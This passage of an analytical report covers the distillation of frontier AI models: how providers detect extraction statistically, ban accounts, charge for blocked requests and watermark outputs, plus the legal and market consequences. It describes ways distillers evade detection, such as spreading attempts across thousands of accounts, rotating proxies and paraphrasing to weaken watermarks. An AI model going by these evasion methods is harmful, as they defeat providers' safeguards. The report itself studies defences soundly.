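Catching every attempt would hardly change the result, because there would still be 9,990 false flags. The provider would have to cut the false positive rate to about 0.01 percent for nine in ten flags to be correct. Precision also depends heavily on how common extraction is. It would be 91 percent if 1 request in 100 were an attempt, and 9 percent if 1 in 10,000 were. If a provider drives distillers away, a larger share of its flags will therefore fall on honest customers, even though its detector is as accurate as before.

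A customer loses one answer to a wrong flag, but closing their account does much more harm, so a provider has good reason to wait for a pattern of flags. Suppose the same 10 million requests come from 10,000 accounts that send 1,000 each. Distillers control 100 of these accounts and hide 100 extraction attempts among 900 ordinary requests in each. A distiller's account then collects about 96 flags on average, and an honest account about 1. If the provider investigates every account with at least 10 flags, it will find essentially all the distillers. An honest account has about a 1 in 9 million chance of reaching 10 flags by bad luck, so the provider would probably not investigate any of the 9,900 honest accounts.

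That calculation assumes that false flags fall on honest customers at random, but an honest customer whose work resembles extraction will trigger the detector repeatedly. If all 9,900 false flags on honest accounts fell on just 99 of them, each would have 100, slightly more than a distiller's account. The provider would then investigate 199 accounts, 99 of them honest. Judging accounts over time removes random errors but leaves consistent ones, so someone still has to find out what the customer is doing.

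Distillers can also avoid the threshold by using more accounts. If they spread the same 10,000 attempts over 5,000 accounts, each account makes only two and will almost never reach 10 flags.

### The campaign OpenAI disclosed in September

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes a campaign spread almost this thinly. *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) gives the timeline. OpenAI traced the earliest activity to 1 July. Activity increased gradually until 24 and 25 July, when there were 16,000 extraction attempts. By 28 July, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000, and OpenAI said it had "fully disrupted" the operation.

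The 16,000 attempts averaged four per user, too few to stand out by volume. A provider can catch such a campaign by counting similar requests across its whole service, or by finding payment details and network connections that the accounts share.

OpenAI banned the accounts, tightened its sign-up and infrastructure controls, expanded its network monitoring and fixed the flaw the operators had used. It said other companies' models had the same flaw.

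OpenAI blamed individuals working on behalf of Moonshot for a "core cluster" of the activity, but said it was unclear whether all of it was connected. It published no technical evidence and told CyberScoop that it was withholding further information for security reasons. Publishing the evidence might well show distillers which traces to remove next time. But outsiders have even less basis for judging the claim than they had for Anthropic's February accusations, when Anthropic at least named the kinds of evidence it had used. OpenAI could stop the campaign without knowing who was behind it, so the lack of public evidence matters mainly to anyone who wants to punish Moonshot.

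### Comparing batches of traffic

OpenAI could recognize a pattern that many of the prompts shared. A provider can also look for an unusual mix of prompts without knowing what a distiller will ask. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) describes a method that compares a batch of incoming prompts with earlier traffic that the provider considers honest.

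A small language model first turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for prompts with similar meanings. For two batches of embeddings, $x_1, \ldots, x_m$ and $y_1, \ldots, y_n$, the detector estimates a quantity called the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} k(x_i, x_j) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} k(y_i, y_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i, y_j)$$

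The function $k$ measures how similar two embeddings are, from nearly 0 for very different ones to 1 for identical ones. The first two terms are the average similarity within each batch, and the third subtracts twice the average similarity between the batches. If prompts have an average similarity of 0.6 within each batch and 0.5 between the batches, the result is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1.0 = 0.2. If all three averages are 0.6, the result is 0, and the detector measures no difference between the batches.

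Two honest batches will also differ slightly by chance. The researchers set the threshold using only honest traffic, so they needed no examples of attacks. They made 1,000 comparisons between honest batches and chose the value that 95 percent of the results stayed below. They then compared each new batch of 1,500 prompts with 20 honest batches and flagged it if the average result exceeded the threshold.

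The researchers tested the detector on 14 pairs of extraction and normal prompts. The extraction prompts included medical questions and text derived from Wikipedia, and the normal ones included real chatbot conversations and film reviews. They also tested six other methods, including PRADA, an earlier detector of model extraction, and Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far prompts lie from the center of normal traffic.

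| Detector | Honest batches wrongly flagged | Caught when 5% of the batch is extraction | Caught at 10% | Caught at 25% | Caught at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| PRADA | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

Mahalanobis distance detected more of the batches with 5 percent extraction, but it also flagged one honest batch in seven. The MMD detector's false positive rate was 0.3 percent, or about six false alarms in 2,100 honest batches (50 for each pair, repeated three times). That is well below the 5 percent its threshold might suggest, probably because averaging over 20 comparisons smooths out chance differences.

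The detector becomes much weaker when extraction is a small part of the traffic. If a share $\rho$ of the batch is extraction, the expected squared MMD is $\rho^2$ times its value for a batch that is all extraction. The signal is therefore a hundredth of its full strength at 10 percent extraction and a four-hundredth at 5 percent. In the example of 10 million requests, extraction was 0.1 percent of all traffic, so the signal would be a millionth of its full strength and the detector would find nothing. A provider would have to apply the detector to single accounts, or to groups of accounts it already suspected of being connected.

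The 0.3 percent figure probably would not hold there, because the honest batches in the test were random samples from the same pool of prompts as the reference batches. A real customer's traffic is much more specialized. An insurer that uses a model only to check claims, for example, would look very unusual next to other customers. The provider could instead compare each customer's traffic with its own past traffic, but that would not work for new accounts, where Anthropic sees the highest concentration of distillation-related abuse.

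### Account bans and charges for blocked requests

Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some less than two hours after they began, according to 许. OpenAI bans thousands or tens of thousands of accounts in a week and removes whole networks at once, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). The pace increased sharply in the summer.

Banning accounts does not stop a well-organized distiller for long. When Anthropic banned accounts in the campaigns it disclosed in February, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security. One proxy network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* describes Chinese companies that spread their traffic over many routes and automatically switched to another when a provider blocked one.

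Banning accounts quickly limits how much each one can collect. If each account made 100 exchanges an hour and lasted two hours, a distiller would need 80,000 accounts to collect the 16 million exchanges in the distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported in February, more than three times as many as those campaigns used. Anthropic also ties reasoning to the account, which makes it harder for a distiller to continue saved conversations in a replacement account.

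Anthropic imposes tighter usage limits on accounts that repeatedly try to extract reasoning. Since 24 September 2026, it has also charged for requests that its safeguards block, as it had done at some earlier time, provided that the safeguard's false positive rate is below 0.1 percent. If a request costs $c$ and a share $s$ of attempts succeeds, the distiller pays on average

$$C_{\text{success}} = \frac{c}{s}$$

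for each success. At 10 cents per request and one success in 100, that is $10. If blocked requests were free, each success would still cost only 10 cents, and the distiller could keep trying until something worked.

Honest customers pay these charges too. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) notes that Anthropic can block a legitimate request and charge for it even though the model never responds. A customer with average requests would waste less than 0.1% of its spending this way, but one whose normal work looks like extraction could waste much more. Anthropic also measures the false positive rate itself and earns money from the requests it wrongly blocks, which is a good reason to let an outsider check the rate.

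### Customers who say they did nothing wrong

*Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a possible case of such a consistent error. On 24 November, someone posted on the forum Hacker News that Anthropic had accused their company of distilling Claude and given it 24 hours to prove otherwise. The poster said the company trained no models but ran automated tests whenever it changed its AI settings. Tests like these send many similar prompts and save the answers, as a distiller would.

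Nobody has confirmed the story. The writer was anonymous, did not publish Anthropic's message and never returned to the discussion, and Anthropic had not commented by 26 November. If it is true, the deadline was harsh. A company can show its test programs and explain where it stores the answers, but it would struggle to prove within a day that nobody has used those answers for training.

OpenAI's customers had similar complaints. 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026) describes user reports of a wave of account closures on 8 November, often without an email. Many of the accounts belonged to people who had resold free API credits, shared a subscription or turned access to OpenAI's coding agent into an API for others. But some users said they had done none of this, including people who used the free version only to read academic papers.

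OpenAI had not explained the closures, and a crackdown on distillation was only one of several theories. The company had recently started limiting how many paid accounts could use the same device or payment card, which would catch resellers but also some families and small offices. In an earlier case, it apologized to a security researcher and restored their account after 11 days. A closure that long could seriously harm a business whose unfinished projects are in the account.

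### Customer privacy and sharing between companies

Monitoring requires a provider to examine what its customers write, which may include medical records or unreleased software. According to CNAS, cloud companies' promises not to share this material with the model's developer may also restrict how the companies use it internally. A cloud company's security, customer safety and sales teams may each hold part of the evidence, and its contract with the developer may not make clear who is responsible for stopping distillation.

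A distiller can send some requests for the same GPT model to OpenAI and others to Microsoft or Amazon, so that each company sees only part of the campaign. Distillers also use several developers' models. eSecurity Planet reports that US agencies named six Chinese companies that had together obtained billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. If Anthropic and OpenAI each see the same suspicious payment card a few times, each may have too little evidence to act alone, but they might have enough if they combined it.

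The companies have started to exchange information. OpenAI shared what it learned from the July campaign with groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, according to Johnson. CNAS considers the Forum a plausible base for regular exchanges but noted in June that xAI was not a member. CNAS also wants the exchanges to include routing services such as OpenRouter, which often know who the end user is.

CNAS suggests a shared database modeled on one that internet companies use against terrorist content. Each member would compute hashes of suspicious prompts and upload them without the text. If hashes from two members matched, that would be evidence of a common campaign. However, a distiller could prevent ordinary hashes from matching by changing one word. Another kind of hash gives similar results for similar prompts, so it could still link the altered versions, but it also reveals more about what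 a customer wrote. Even an ordinary hash lets someone who guesses a prompt check the guess, so hashing protects a long confidential document much better than a short, common question.

US antitrust law creates a further doubt because the companies are competitors, and they would be exchanging information about customers whom each might then refuse to serve. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that companies could exchange details of cyber threats without antitrust trouble if they set up the exchange properly. The two agencies' reason was that such details are narrow and technical, and do not cover prices or other commercially sensitive matters. Congress added an antitrust exemption for cyber threat indicators in 2015. But these indicators usually concern malicious software or network intrusions, while a distiller misuses a service that it is often paying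 for.

The Stored Communications Act restricts what a provider may disclose about its customers' communications and records. One exception allows disclosure for the "protection of the rights or property of the provider". OpenAI can plausibly rely on this exception when it reports an account that is distilling its own models. It is less clear whether Amazon could rely on it to protect Anthropic's model, or whether it covers routine sharing across the industry.

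CNAS proposed that the Justice Department and the FTC issue joint guidance on antitrust law and the Stored Communications Act. The guidance would allow companies to share account indicators, network origins, patterns of behavior and hashed prompts, but not legitimate users' personal information or commercially sensitive data. This would probably make company lawyers less cautious about antitrust, since the two agencies enforce much of that law. It would help less with the Stored Communications Act because, as CNAS acknowledges, guidance can clarify the existing exceptions but cannot expand them. A court might also rule that a hash of a customer's prompt contains some of the prompt's content.

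A distiller blocked by one company can switch to a less protected model. Better sharing of information about distillers would make this harder, and Anthropic published its results partly to persuade other developers and hosting companies to build similar defenses. But a company that blocks a distiller loses a paying customer, possibly to a competitor it has warned.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

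If monitoring fails, a developer may still find evidence in the student model. A watermark is a slight statistical preference that the developer adds to its model's choice of words. For example, a secret key could divide the possible next tokens into two equal groups at each position, and the model could choose from the first group a little more often than chance. A student trained on enough of this text may acquire the same preference. The developer can test for it by collecting $n$ tokens from the student and counting the number $g$ that belong to the first group:

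$$z = \frac{g - n/2}{\sqrt{n}/2}$$

If 5,200 of 10,000 tokens are in that group, $z$ is 4. If the tokens are independent, a model with no connection to the watermark would score that high about once in 30,000 tests.

A fingerprint is some other distinctive behavior that a student model can pick up, such as an odd answer to a question that almost nobody would ask. The developer may plant it or find it in the model later. An ordinary similarity is weaker evidence of distillation. For example, a model that occasionally calls itself Claude may have learned to do so from conversations that people posted online.

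A strong watermark match can show that text from the teacher probably reached the student, but not how. The student's developer might have used fraudulent accounts, bought transcripts from a data vendor, or trained on another model that had already learned from the teacher. Determining which happened would require account records. Paraphrasing the answers before training can weaken a watermark, and using the teacher only to grade the student's work may leave none. Open-weight models are the easiest to test because anyone can run them as often as necessary. Testing a model available only through an API would require many unusual requests, which its provider could detect and block.

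## Terms of service and intellectual property law

A developer can stop a distiller from collecting more answers by closing its account, but needs a legal claim to obtain compensation or an order to stop using the answers already collected. The most obvious claim is breach of contract, because the leading American developers all require their customers to agree not to build competing models.

### What the contracts forbid

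OpenAI's agreement with business customers forbids them from using outputs "to develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services". This wording is from the online version of May 2025, and the edition for US government agencies, approved in April 2026, has the same clause. Anthropic's terms for schools have a broader clause, which covers any competing product or service, whether or not it is a model. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such documents, found the same wording in Anthropic's commercial terms. Google's terms for the Gemini API forbid developing models that compete with its services.

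| Developer | What customers may not do | Exceptions | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Use outputs to develop competing AI models, attempt model extraction, trade API keys, evade usage limits | Private models that mainly classify or organize data; customizing OpenAI's own models with its tools | Suspension, termination, damages |
| Anthropic | Use Claude to build a competing product or train a competing model, resell access, help others do either | Whatever Anthropic expressly approves | Warning, slower service, limits, suspension, termination |
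| Google | Use the Gemini API to develop competing models | None in the clause itself | Loss of access |

Under OpenAI's exception, a retailer could use a GPT model to label customer complaints and train a small model on the labels to sort future ones. If it then sold the small model to other retailers, the exception would no longer apply, and it would have to work out whether the model competes with OpenAI. This is getting harder because each new OpenAI product widens the clause on competing models, even when its wording stays the same. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, cover products for healthcare, financial services, synthetic voices and website building.

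Anthropic's usage policy, in the version effective from 12 November 2026, also prohibits training other AI models on Claude's outputs without prior authorization, according to ConductAtlas. A customer whose model does not compete with Anthropic's products may therefore comply with the commercial terms and still need permission. Anthropic can act on a suspected violation without proving that it occurred.

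OpenAI's agreement has unusually detailed rules on damages. Neither side can normally claim lost profits from the other, but OpenAI can if the customer breaks the restrictions on use. The agreement also limits total damages to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, unless the misconduct was willful or grossly negligent. If a customer paid $1 million in a year and trained a rival model that cost OpenAI $50 million in sales, OpenAI could recover at most $1 million unless it proved willful misconduct or gross negligence. Using thousands of fake accounts would be strong evidence of willfulness, but the limit might still protect a startup that had misjudged what "compete" means.

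Most disputes under the agreement go to a private arbitrator, though OpenAI can ask a court for an order to stop unauthorized use. ConductAtlas found the same damages limit and arbitration requirement in a newer version dated 1 January 2026.

### Who has agreed to the terms

A contract binds only those who accepted it, and many distillers may never have accepted the model developer's terms. OpenAI's agreement holds the account holder responsible for everything its users do and forbids reselling access. A reseller that serves a distiller therefore breaks the agreement in two ways, but the distiller may have agreed only to the reseller's terms. OpenAI could sue the reseller, but a small business operating through accounts in other people's names is hard to find and probably could not pay much.

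A company may also train on outputs that someone else collected. Legal Layer's *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?*, a legal guide for software developers, describes a hypothetical case in which one laboratory harvests and publishes OpenAI's outputs and a second laboratory, which made no promise to OpenAI, trains on them. SenseTime could make a similar argument about the Claude transcripts it allegedly bought from data vendors.

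If a distiller's employee accepted the terms under a false name, the developer would have to give the arbitrator evidence linking the account to the distiller, such as payment records and network addresses. OpenAI declined to publish this kind of evidence about the July campaign.

Winning a case against a Chinese company might still achieve little. An arbitrator in San Francisco could order Moonshot to pay, but if the company had too few assets in the United States, OpenAI would have to ask a Chinese court to enforce the award. China belongs to the main treaty on enforcing foreign arbitration awards, but its courts can refuse on public policy grounds, and the case would concern an industry that the Chinese government supports. A California court's order to stop training would have no direct force in China.

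### Why developers seldom enforce the clauses

Developers have rarely enforced these clauses against American companies either, so distance cannot fully explain the lack of enforcement. Lambert writes in Interconnects that, before the recent Chinese cases, he knew of only one prominent case of a provider restricting corporate accounts. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025 over what it considered use by a competitor.

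Elon Musk's testimony shows how little the clauses have constrained large companies. Musk conceded in a Californian federal court that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* quotes his defence that "It is standard practice to use other AIs to validate your AI". The trial concerned OpenAI's obligations as a charity, so the court did not have to decide whether xAI had broken OpenAI's terms. OpenAI does not appear to have sued xAI over the distillation, even though xAI is an American company that it could easily sue in California and xAI's founder had made the admission under oath.

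The admission is also vague, since "partly" leaves open which models xAI used, how many outputs it collected and what it did with them. Sarah Tishler, the trade secrets lawyer who wrote the Beck Reed Riden article, expects other companies to argue, as Musk did, that they used a rival's model only to check their own. Testing and training both involve large numbers of structured queries, so a plaintiff would struggle to prove that the answers went into training. But OpenAI's contract prohibits using outputs to "develop" a competing model, and testing is part of development, so the distinction might not help a defendant there.

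A developer that sues also has to reveal much about itself. The defendant could demand documents about how the developer trained its own models, perhaps including any use of competitors' outputs. Legal Layer lists Musk's SpaceXAI among the providers that forbid customers from using their outputs to build competing models, so the company would be in an awkward position as either plaintiff or defendant.

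Developers have so far preferred publicity and account bans to lawsuits. Anthropic had announced no lawsuits when it accused three Chinese companies in February (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*). In June it accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). By early December 2026, neither Anthropic, OpenAI nor Google appeared to have sued anyone for distillation.

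### Copyright and patents

Intellectual property law could in principle apply to distillers who never accepted a contract, but copyright is a poor basis for a claim. US copyright protects human authorship, and the developer usually contributes none to a model's answers. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, adds that copyright can protect a model's software code, but that distillation does not copy it.

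Developers have also assigned any rights they might have in outputs to their customers. OpenAI's agreement does this, and Anthropic's commercial terms do the same, according to ConductAtlas. A developer would therefore have little basis for accusing a customer of infringing copyright in text that the customer owns.

Fair use, which permits some copying without permission, would therefore matter only if a developer first established a copyright. Even then, a distiller could not be sure of winning on fair use. Courts held that ROSS Intelligence's use of Westlaw's case summaries to train a rival legal search tool was not fair use. The appeals court distinguished the tool from generative AI in September 2026, as The Rio Times reported in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). Two Californian judges had accepted fair use for generative models in 2025.

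European law allows anyone to mine copyrighted works for training unless the rightsholder has opted out. The permission covers only works that the user can lawfully access, so Legal Layer concludes that it does not apply to someone who gains access with fraudulent credentials.

Patents are no better suited to the problem. A patent protects a particular invention, such as a training method or model architecture, and a student model can learn to give similar answers without using the patented invention. Sokhansanj notes that the leading developers have not alleged patent infringement.

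### Whether mass extraction takes a trade secret

Trade secret law is a more plausible basis for a claim against distillers. US law protects information that is valuable because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out, if the owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. Model weights and training methods easily qualify, as Tishler points out. But a distiller obtains only answers that anyone with an account could request, so Sokhansanj thinks a claim based on them would very probably fail. The law also expressly permits reverse engineering, which means studying a product to learn how it works.

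The best argument on the other side relies on *Compulife Software v. Newman*, a case about life insurance quotes. The defendants sent a bot to a public website, where any visitor could get a free quote, and collected more than 43 million quotes in four days. A federal appeals court held in 2020 that the defendants might still have misappropriated the collection as a whole, because "a robot can collect more quotes than any human practicably could". It compared the scraping to photographing a secret from the air. A lower court later found the defendants liable, and the appeals court agreed in 2024, according to Legal Layer.

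Tishler thinks a court could easily extend this reasoning to distillation. Anyone may ask Claude a question, but no ordinary customer could collect answers on the scale Anthropic reported in February.

The analogy is imperfect because Claude's weights do not contain a stored list of answers, whereas the quotes were pieces of Compulife's database. Someone who gathered enough quotes had a copy of a substantial part of that database, but no number of exchanges with Claude would yield a copy of its weights. The student model has its own weights and learns to behave somewhat like Claude. Legal Layer supports the trade secret theory but concedes that learning how a product works from what it does is reverse engineering. No court has tested whether the theory extends to distillation.

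Legal Layer tries to get around this by arguing that the right to reverse engineer a product belongs to someone who owns it free of restrictions. An API customer has only conditional permission to use the model. Courts have enforced contracts that ban reverse engineering, as in *Bowers v. Baystate*. The trade secrets statute also classes breach of a duty to maintain secrecy and electronic espionage as improper ways to acquire a secret.

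*Bowers* supports this theory less than it seems to, because the court enforced a promise not to reverse engineer under contract law. Breaking such a promise does not necessarily turn the study of a product into misappropriation. The argument from a duty of secrecy is also weak, because OpenAI's customers promise not to compete with its models but own the answers and have no general duty to keep them secret. The electronic espionage argument is stronger when a distiller used false accounts and disguised its traffic, but a court would still have to decide what secret the distiller acquired.

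Hidden reasoning could qualify as a trade secret. Sokhansanj accepted that the analysis would change if distillers obtained complete, nonpublic reasoning, but wrote in July 2026 that there was no evidence of this. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that distillers had captured hidden reasoning. Developers encrypt this text, which shows that they tried to keep it secret, and their own experiments with student models are evidence that it has value.

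A claim limited to hidden traces would therefore be much stronger than one covering ordinary answers. However, OpenAI's agreement gives the customer all "output from the Services based on the Input", so the distiller could argue that this includes a trace produced in response to its own prompt. OpenAI would presumably answer that it never intended to transfer text it was hiding.

Trade secret law can also apply to people who did not extract the secret themselves, if they knew or had reason to know that someone had obtained it improperly. Tishler gives the example of a startup that builds a product on an open-weight model and later learns that the model's developer distilled it in breach of another company's terms. It is unclear how much the startup should have investigated before downloading the model. Proving what the startup knew would be difficult, particularly if several companies had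 cleaned and mixed the data beforehand.

Tishler found no published decision on whether distillation misappropriates trade secrets. The closest case began on 26 February 2025, when the medical AI company OpenEvidence sued Pathway Medical, a Canadian competitor. OpenEvidence alleged that extracting data from a generative AI system was both trade secret misappropriation and breach of contract, according to Patently-O's *OpenEvidence v. Pathway* (2025). Sokhansanj describes a jailbreaking suit, apparently this one, that settled before the court considered the merits.

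Other AI companies have brought trade secret cases, but not about distillation. Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas* reports that a judge dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI in June 2026 and that Apple sued OpenAI in July. Apple alleges that departing engineers took confidential hardware designs. OpenAI denies this.

### False accounts and computer fraud

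The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to people who enter a computer system without authorization or go beyond the access they have. It does not obviously cover a distiller who logs in normally and pays for every request. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant used a valid login to look up a license plate for money. The Supreme Court held that this did not violate the act, because the sergeant had permission to use the database, though not for that purpose. Sokhansanj concludes that breaking a provider's terms is generally not enough by itself to violate the act.

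This limit protects honest users as well as distillers. Without it, a student who trained a small competing model on answers from a paid account could face federal prosecution for breaking a clause that few customers read.

In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld the convictions of defendants who entered other people's credentials on a public state website to get records protected by a login. Sokhansanj argues that the same law could apply to distillers who use false accounts, misrepresented credentials or proxies to return after a provider has cut them off. On this view, the clearest wrong is the fraudulent access, which a prosecutor could prove without showing that the answers improved anyone's model.

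The comparison with *Cuomo* is strongest when a distiller uses another person's account without permission or returns after a ban. It is weaker when the distiller opens a new account under a false name, because the defendants in *Cuomo* obtained protected records, while this distiller gets the same answers as any paying customer. A court might treat a regional ban as a barrier to access or only as a condition of sale, and that difference matters under *Van Buren*.

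Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* supports much harsher measures than Sokhansanj does, but it also suggests that computer fraud may fit these campaigns better than trade secret theft. It adds that the United States would have trouble enforcing indictments against people in China. Prosecution would be a more credible threat to resellers and proxy operators with staff or assets in countries that cooperate with American courts.

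Computer fraud law would not cover some distillation, including distillation by a domestic rival that opens accounts in its own name. In those cases, a developer would have to rely on its contract.

### Whether developers need a new right in outputs

According to Just Security, Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, recommended in congressional testimony in May 2025 that Congress make it a crime to intentionally distill a model in violation of its terms of service. Such a law would give private contracts unusual power, because OpenAI could change what counted as a crime by rewriting its competitor clause or by launching a product that competed with someone's distilled model.

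Supporters of stronger protection argue that if copying a model is cheap enough, a company may decide not to build the next one. Tishler cites reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 cost more than $2 billion to develop, while DeepSeek's R1 took about $6 million in training compute. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the second figure leaves out most of DeepSeek's costs, but the argument does not depend on exact figures.

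The European Union already protects some investments in this way. Its database right can stop others from extracting a large part of a database even when copyright does not protect the contents. Legal Layer notes that the United States has no real equivalent.

Opponents answer that developers built their models from other people's work. Sokhansanj mentions published research, open-source software and the enormous body of human writing used in training. After Anthropic made its accusations in February, critics pointed out that the company had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had downloaded pirated copies of their books. The settlement came to about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. Musk called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale".

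Just Security distinguishes the Chinese companies' distillation from Anthropic's use of books because the Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts and American courts can hold American developers responsible for infringement. That is a good reason to punish the fraud, whatever Anthropic did with books, but it doesn't justify a general right in outputs, which would also restrict people who committed no fraud. In the book authors' lawsuit against Anthropic, the judge accepted that training on books could be fair use, and the company paid to settle claims about how it had obtained its copies. An equivalent rule for distillation would let people learn from outputs they acquired honestly.

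A new right in outputs might go to customers rather than developers, because OpenAI and Anthropic's current contracts assign the companies' rights in outputs to customers. Developers could rewrite the contracts to keep the right, but a company that had paid for a report or a program might then need permission to reuse it. People who train models on web pages would also have difficulty avoiding protected text, because those pages already include AI-written text that is often unlabeled.

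Sokhansanj also worries that such a right would concentrate the industry further and would rather have the government help developers share information and bring computer fraud cases. Stronger measures could follow if CAISI found that distillation materially increases dangerous capabilities.

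## Effects on revenue, prices and competition

A developer pays to build a frontier model before selling access to it, and recovers the money by charging more for answers than they cost to produce. It can do this only until a cheaper model does the same work nearly as well. Distillation can make that happen sooner because, according to Anthropic, it lets a rival imitate a model's abilities for a fraction of the development time and cost.

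Suppose a model costs $F$ to develop and stays on sale for $L$ months. After running costs, it earns $\pi_1$ a month until a close rival arrives in month $\tau$, and $\pi_2$ a month from then on. Its total profit is

$$\Pi = \pi_1\tau + \pi_2(L-\tau) - F$$

Suppose a model costs $2 billion to develop, sells for 12 months, and earns $300 million a month until a rival model arrives and $100 million a month afterwards. If the rival arrives after six months, the developer makes a profit of $400 million. If it arrives after four, the developer only breaks even. Each extra month of lead is worth $200 million.

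A developer that replaces its models quickly loses less revenue to distillation. If a rival needs four months to catch up with a model that is on sale for five, it competes with that model for only the last month. The rival might also have caught up eventually without distillation, in which case the developer loses revenue only for the months that distillation saved. Nobody has measured how many months distillation saved for any Chinese model.

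### Prices and market shares

*State of AI 2026* (2026), from the routing service OpenRouter, covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens from December 2025 to November 2026. Open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 31 percent in the first week to 78 percent in the week of 23 November. Closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending.

The report's figures also give an estimate of average prices. In November, AI agents accounted for 79 percent of tokens and 54 percent of spending. Their tokens cost about 12 cents per million, so the average for all customers was about 18 cents. Dividing this average between the two kinds of model gives the prices in the table.

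| OpenRouter, week of 9 November 2026 | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 27% | 73% |
| Share of spending (approximate) | 74% | 26% |
| Estimated average price per million tokens | $0.48 | $0.06 |

Closed models cost about eight times as much per token as open-weight models. Some of that difference reflects the better answers closed models give, and some of the open-weight tokens may have been free.

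Both averages are far below the list prices of the best models. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, costs $16 per million input tokens and $80 per million output tokens in its fast mode. Agents resend the same text many times, and providers charge much less for text they have cached. On OpenRouter, an ordinary input token costs nearly 8 times as much as a cached one, and an output token 28 times as much.

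Chinese models handled 53 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter in the week ending 22 November, about 111 trillion of 210 trillion, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). DeepSeek models ranked first and second. American companies sent about 58 percent of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models in July 2026, up from less than 10 percent in early 2025, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*.

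OpenRouter, however, is a small and unusual part of the market. TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026) put it at 1 to 2 percent of the world's token volume in February and noted that it attracts users of open models. Its customers spent roughly $32 million in the week of 9 November (182 trillion tokens at 18 cents per million), while Anthropic's revenue averaged about $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter. OpenRouter's figures are therefore a poor guide to what large companies buy, though a good one to what price-conscious software developers choose.

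Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) warned in July that Chinese developers could turn leading American models into "expensive niche products". The spending figures support a milder version. Customers seem to send routine work to cheap models and keep paying for closed ones when a mistake would be expensive. The investor Tunguz (2025) described the same division in December, writing that even drastic price differences did not fully shift demand. The open-weight share of tokens has more than doubled since then, so customers now trust cheap models with much more of their work.

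OpenRouter's average price per token fell 84 percent between early January and late November 2026. Part of the drop came from customers moving to cheaper models and agents resending more cached text, so the average does not show how much any particular model's price fell.

### Anthropic's results

Distillation does not appear to have destroyed the premium for leading models. Anthropic has reported the largest distillation campaigns, yet its revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). Sales might have grown even faster without distillation, but rivals clearly had not made Claude hard to sell.

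Anthropic's third quarter was still disappointing, with slower growth and a return to an operating loss (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). EconoTimes put the loss at $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. New model pricing and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Competition may have forced some of these reductions, but that competition could have come from American companies as easily as Chinese ones. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the weak quarter to causes unrelated to distillation: customers' dislike of several Claude Opus versions, problems with data retention for Claude Fable, and the quality of OpenAI's Astra.

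The business newsletter Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* describes a longer-term danger for AI developers, the "bear case", in which each developer's advantage is brief, free models become good enough, and the developers never recover their costs. Distillation would make this more likely, but so would independent progress on open-weight models, which no restriction on outputs can stop. Stratechery expects developers to protect themselves by moving closer to the user, with products that are harder to switch away from than a model.

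Anthropic is particularly exposed to a sudden fall in prices because its costs are hard to reduce. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company has committed to $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, mostly for computing and infrastructure, while its customers can leave at any time. If a cheaper rival took some of those customers, Anthropic would lose the revenue and still owe most of what it had committed to pay.

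There is little sign so far that copying discourages investment. Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it, according to Mowshowitz, and it already knew about the distillation campaigns when it made its enormous commitments. Investors may, however, be counting on the company to stop the campaigns.

### The revenue Anthropic refused

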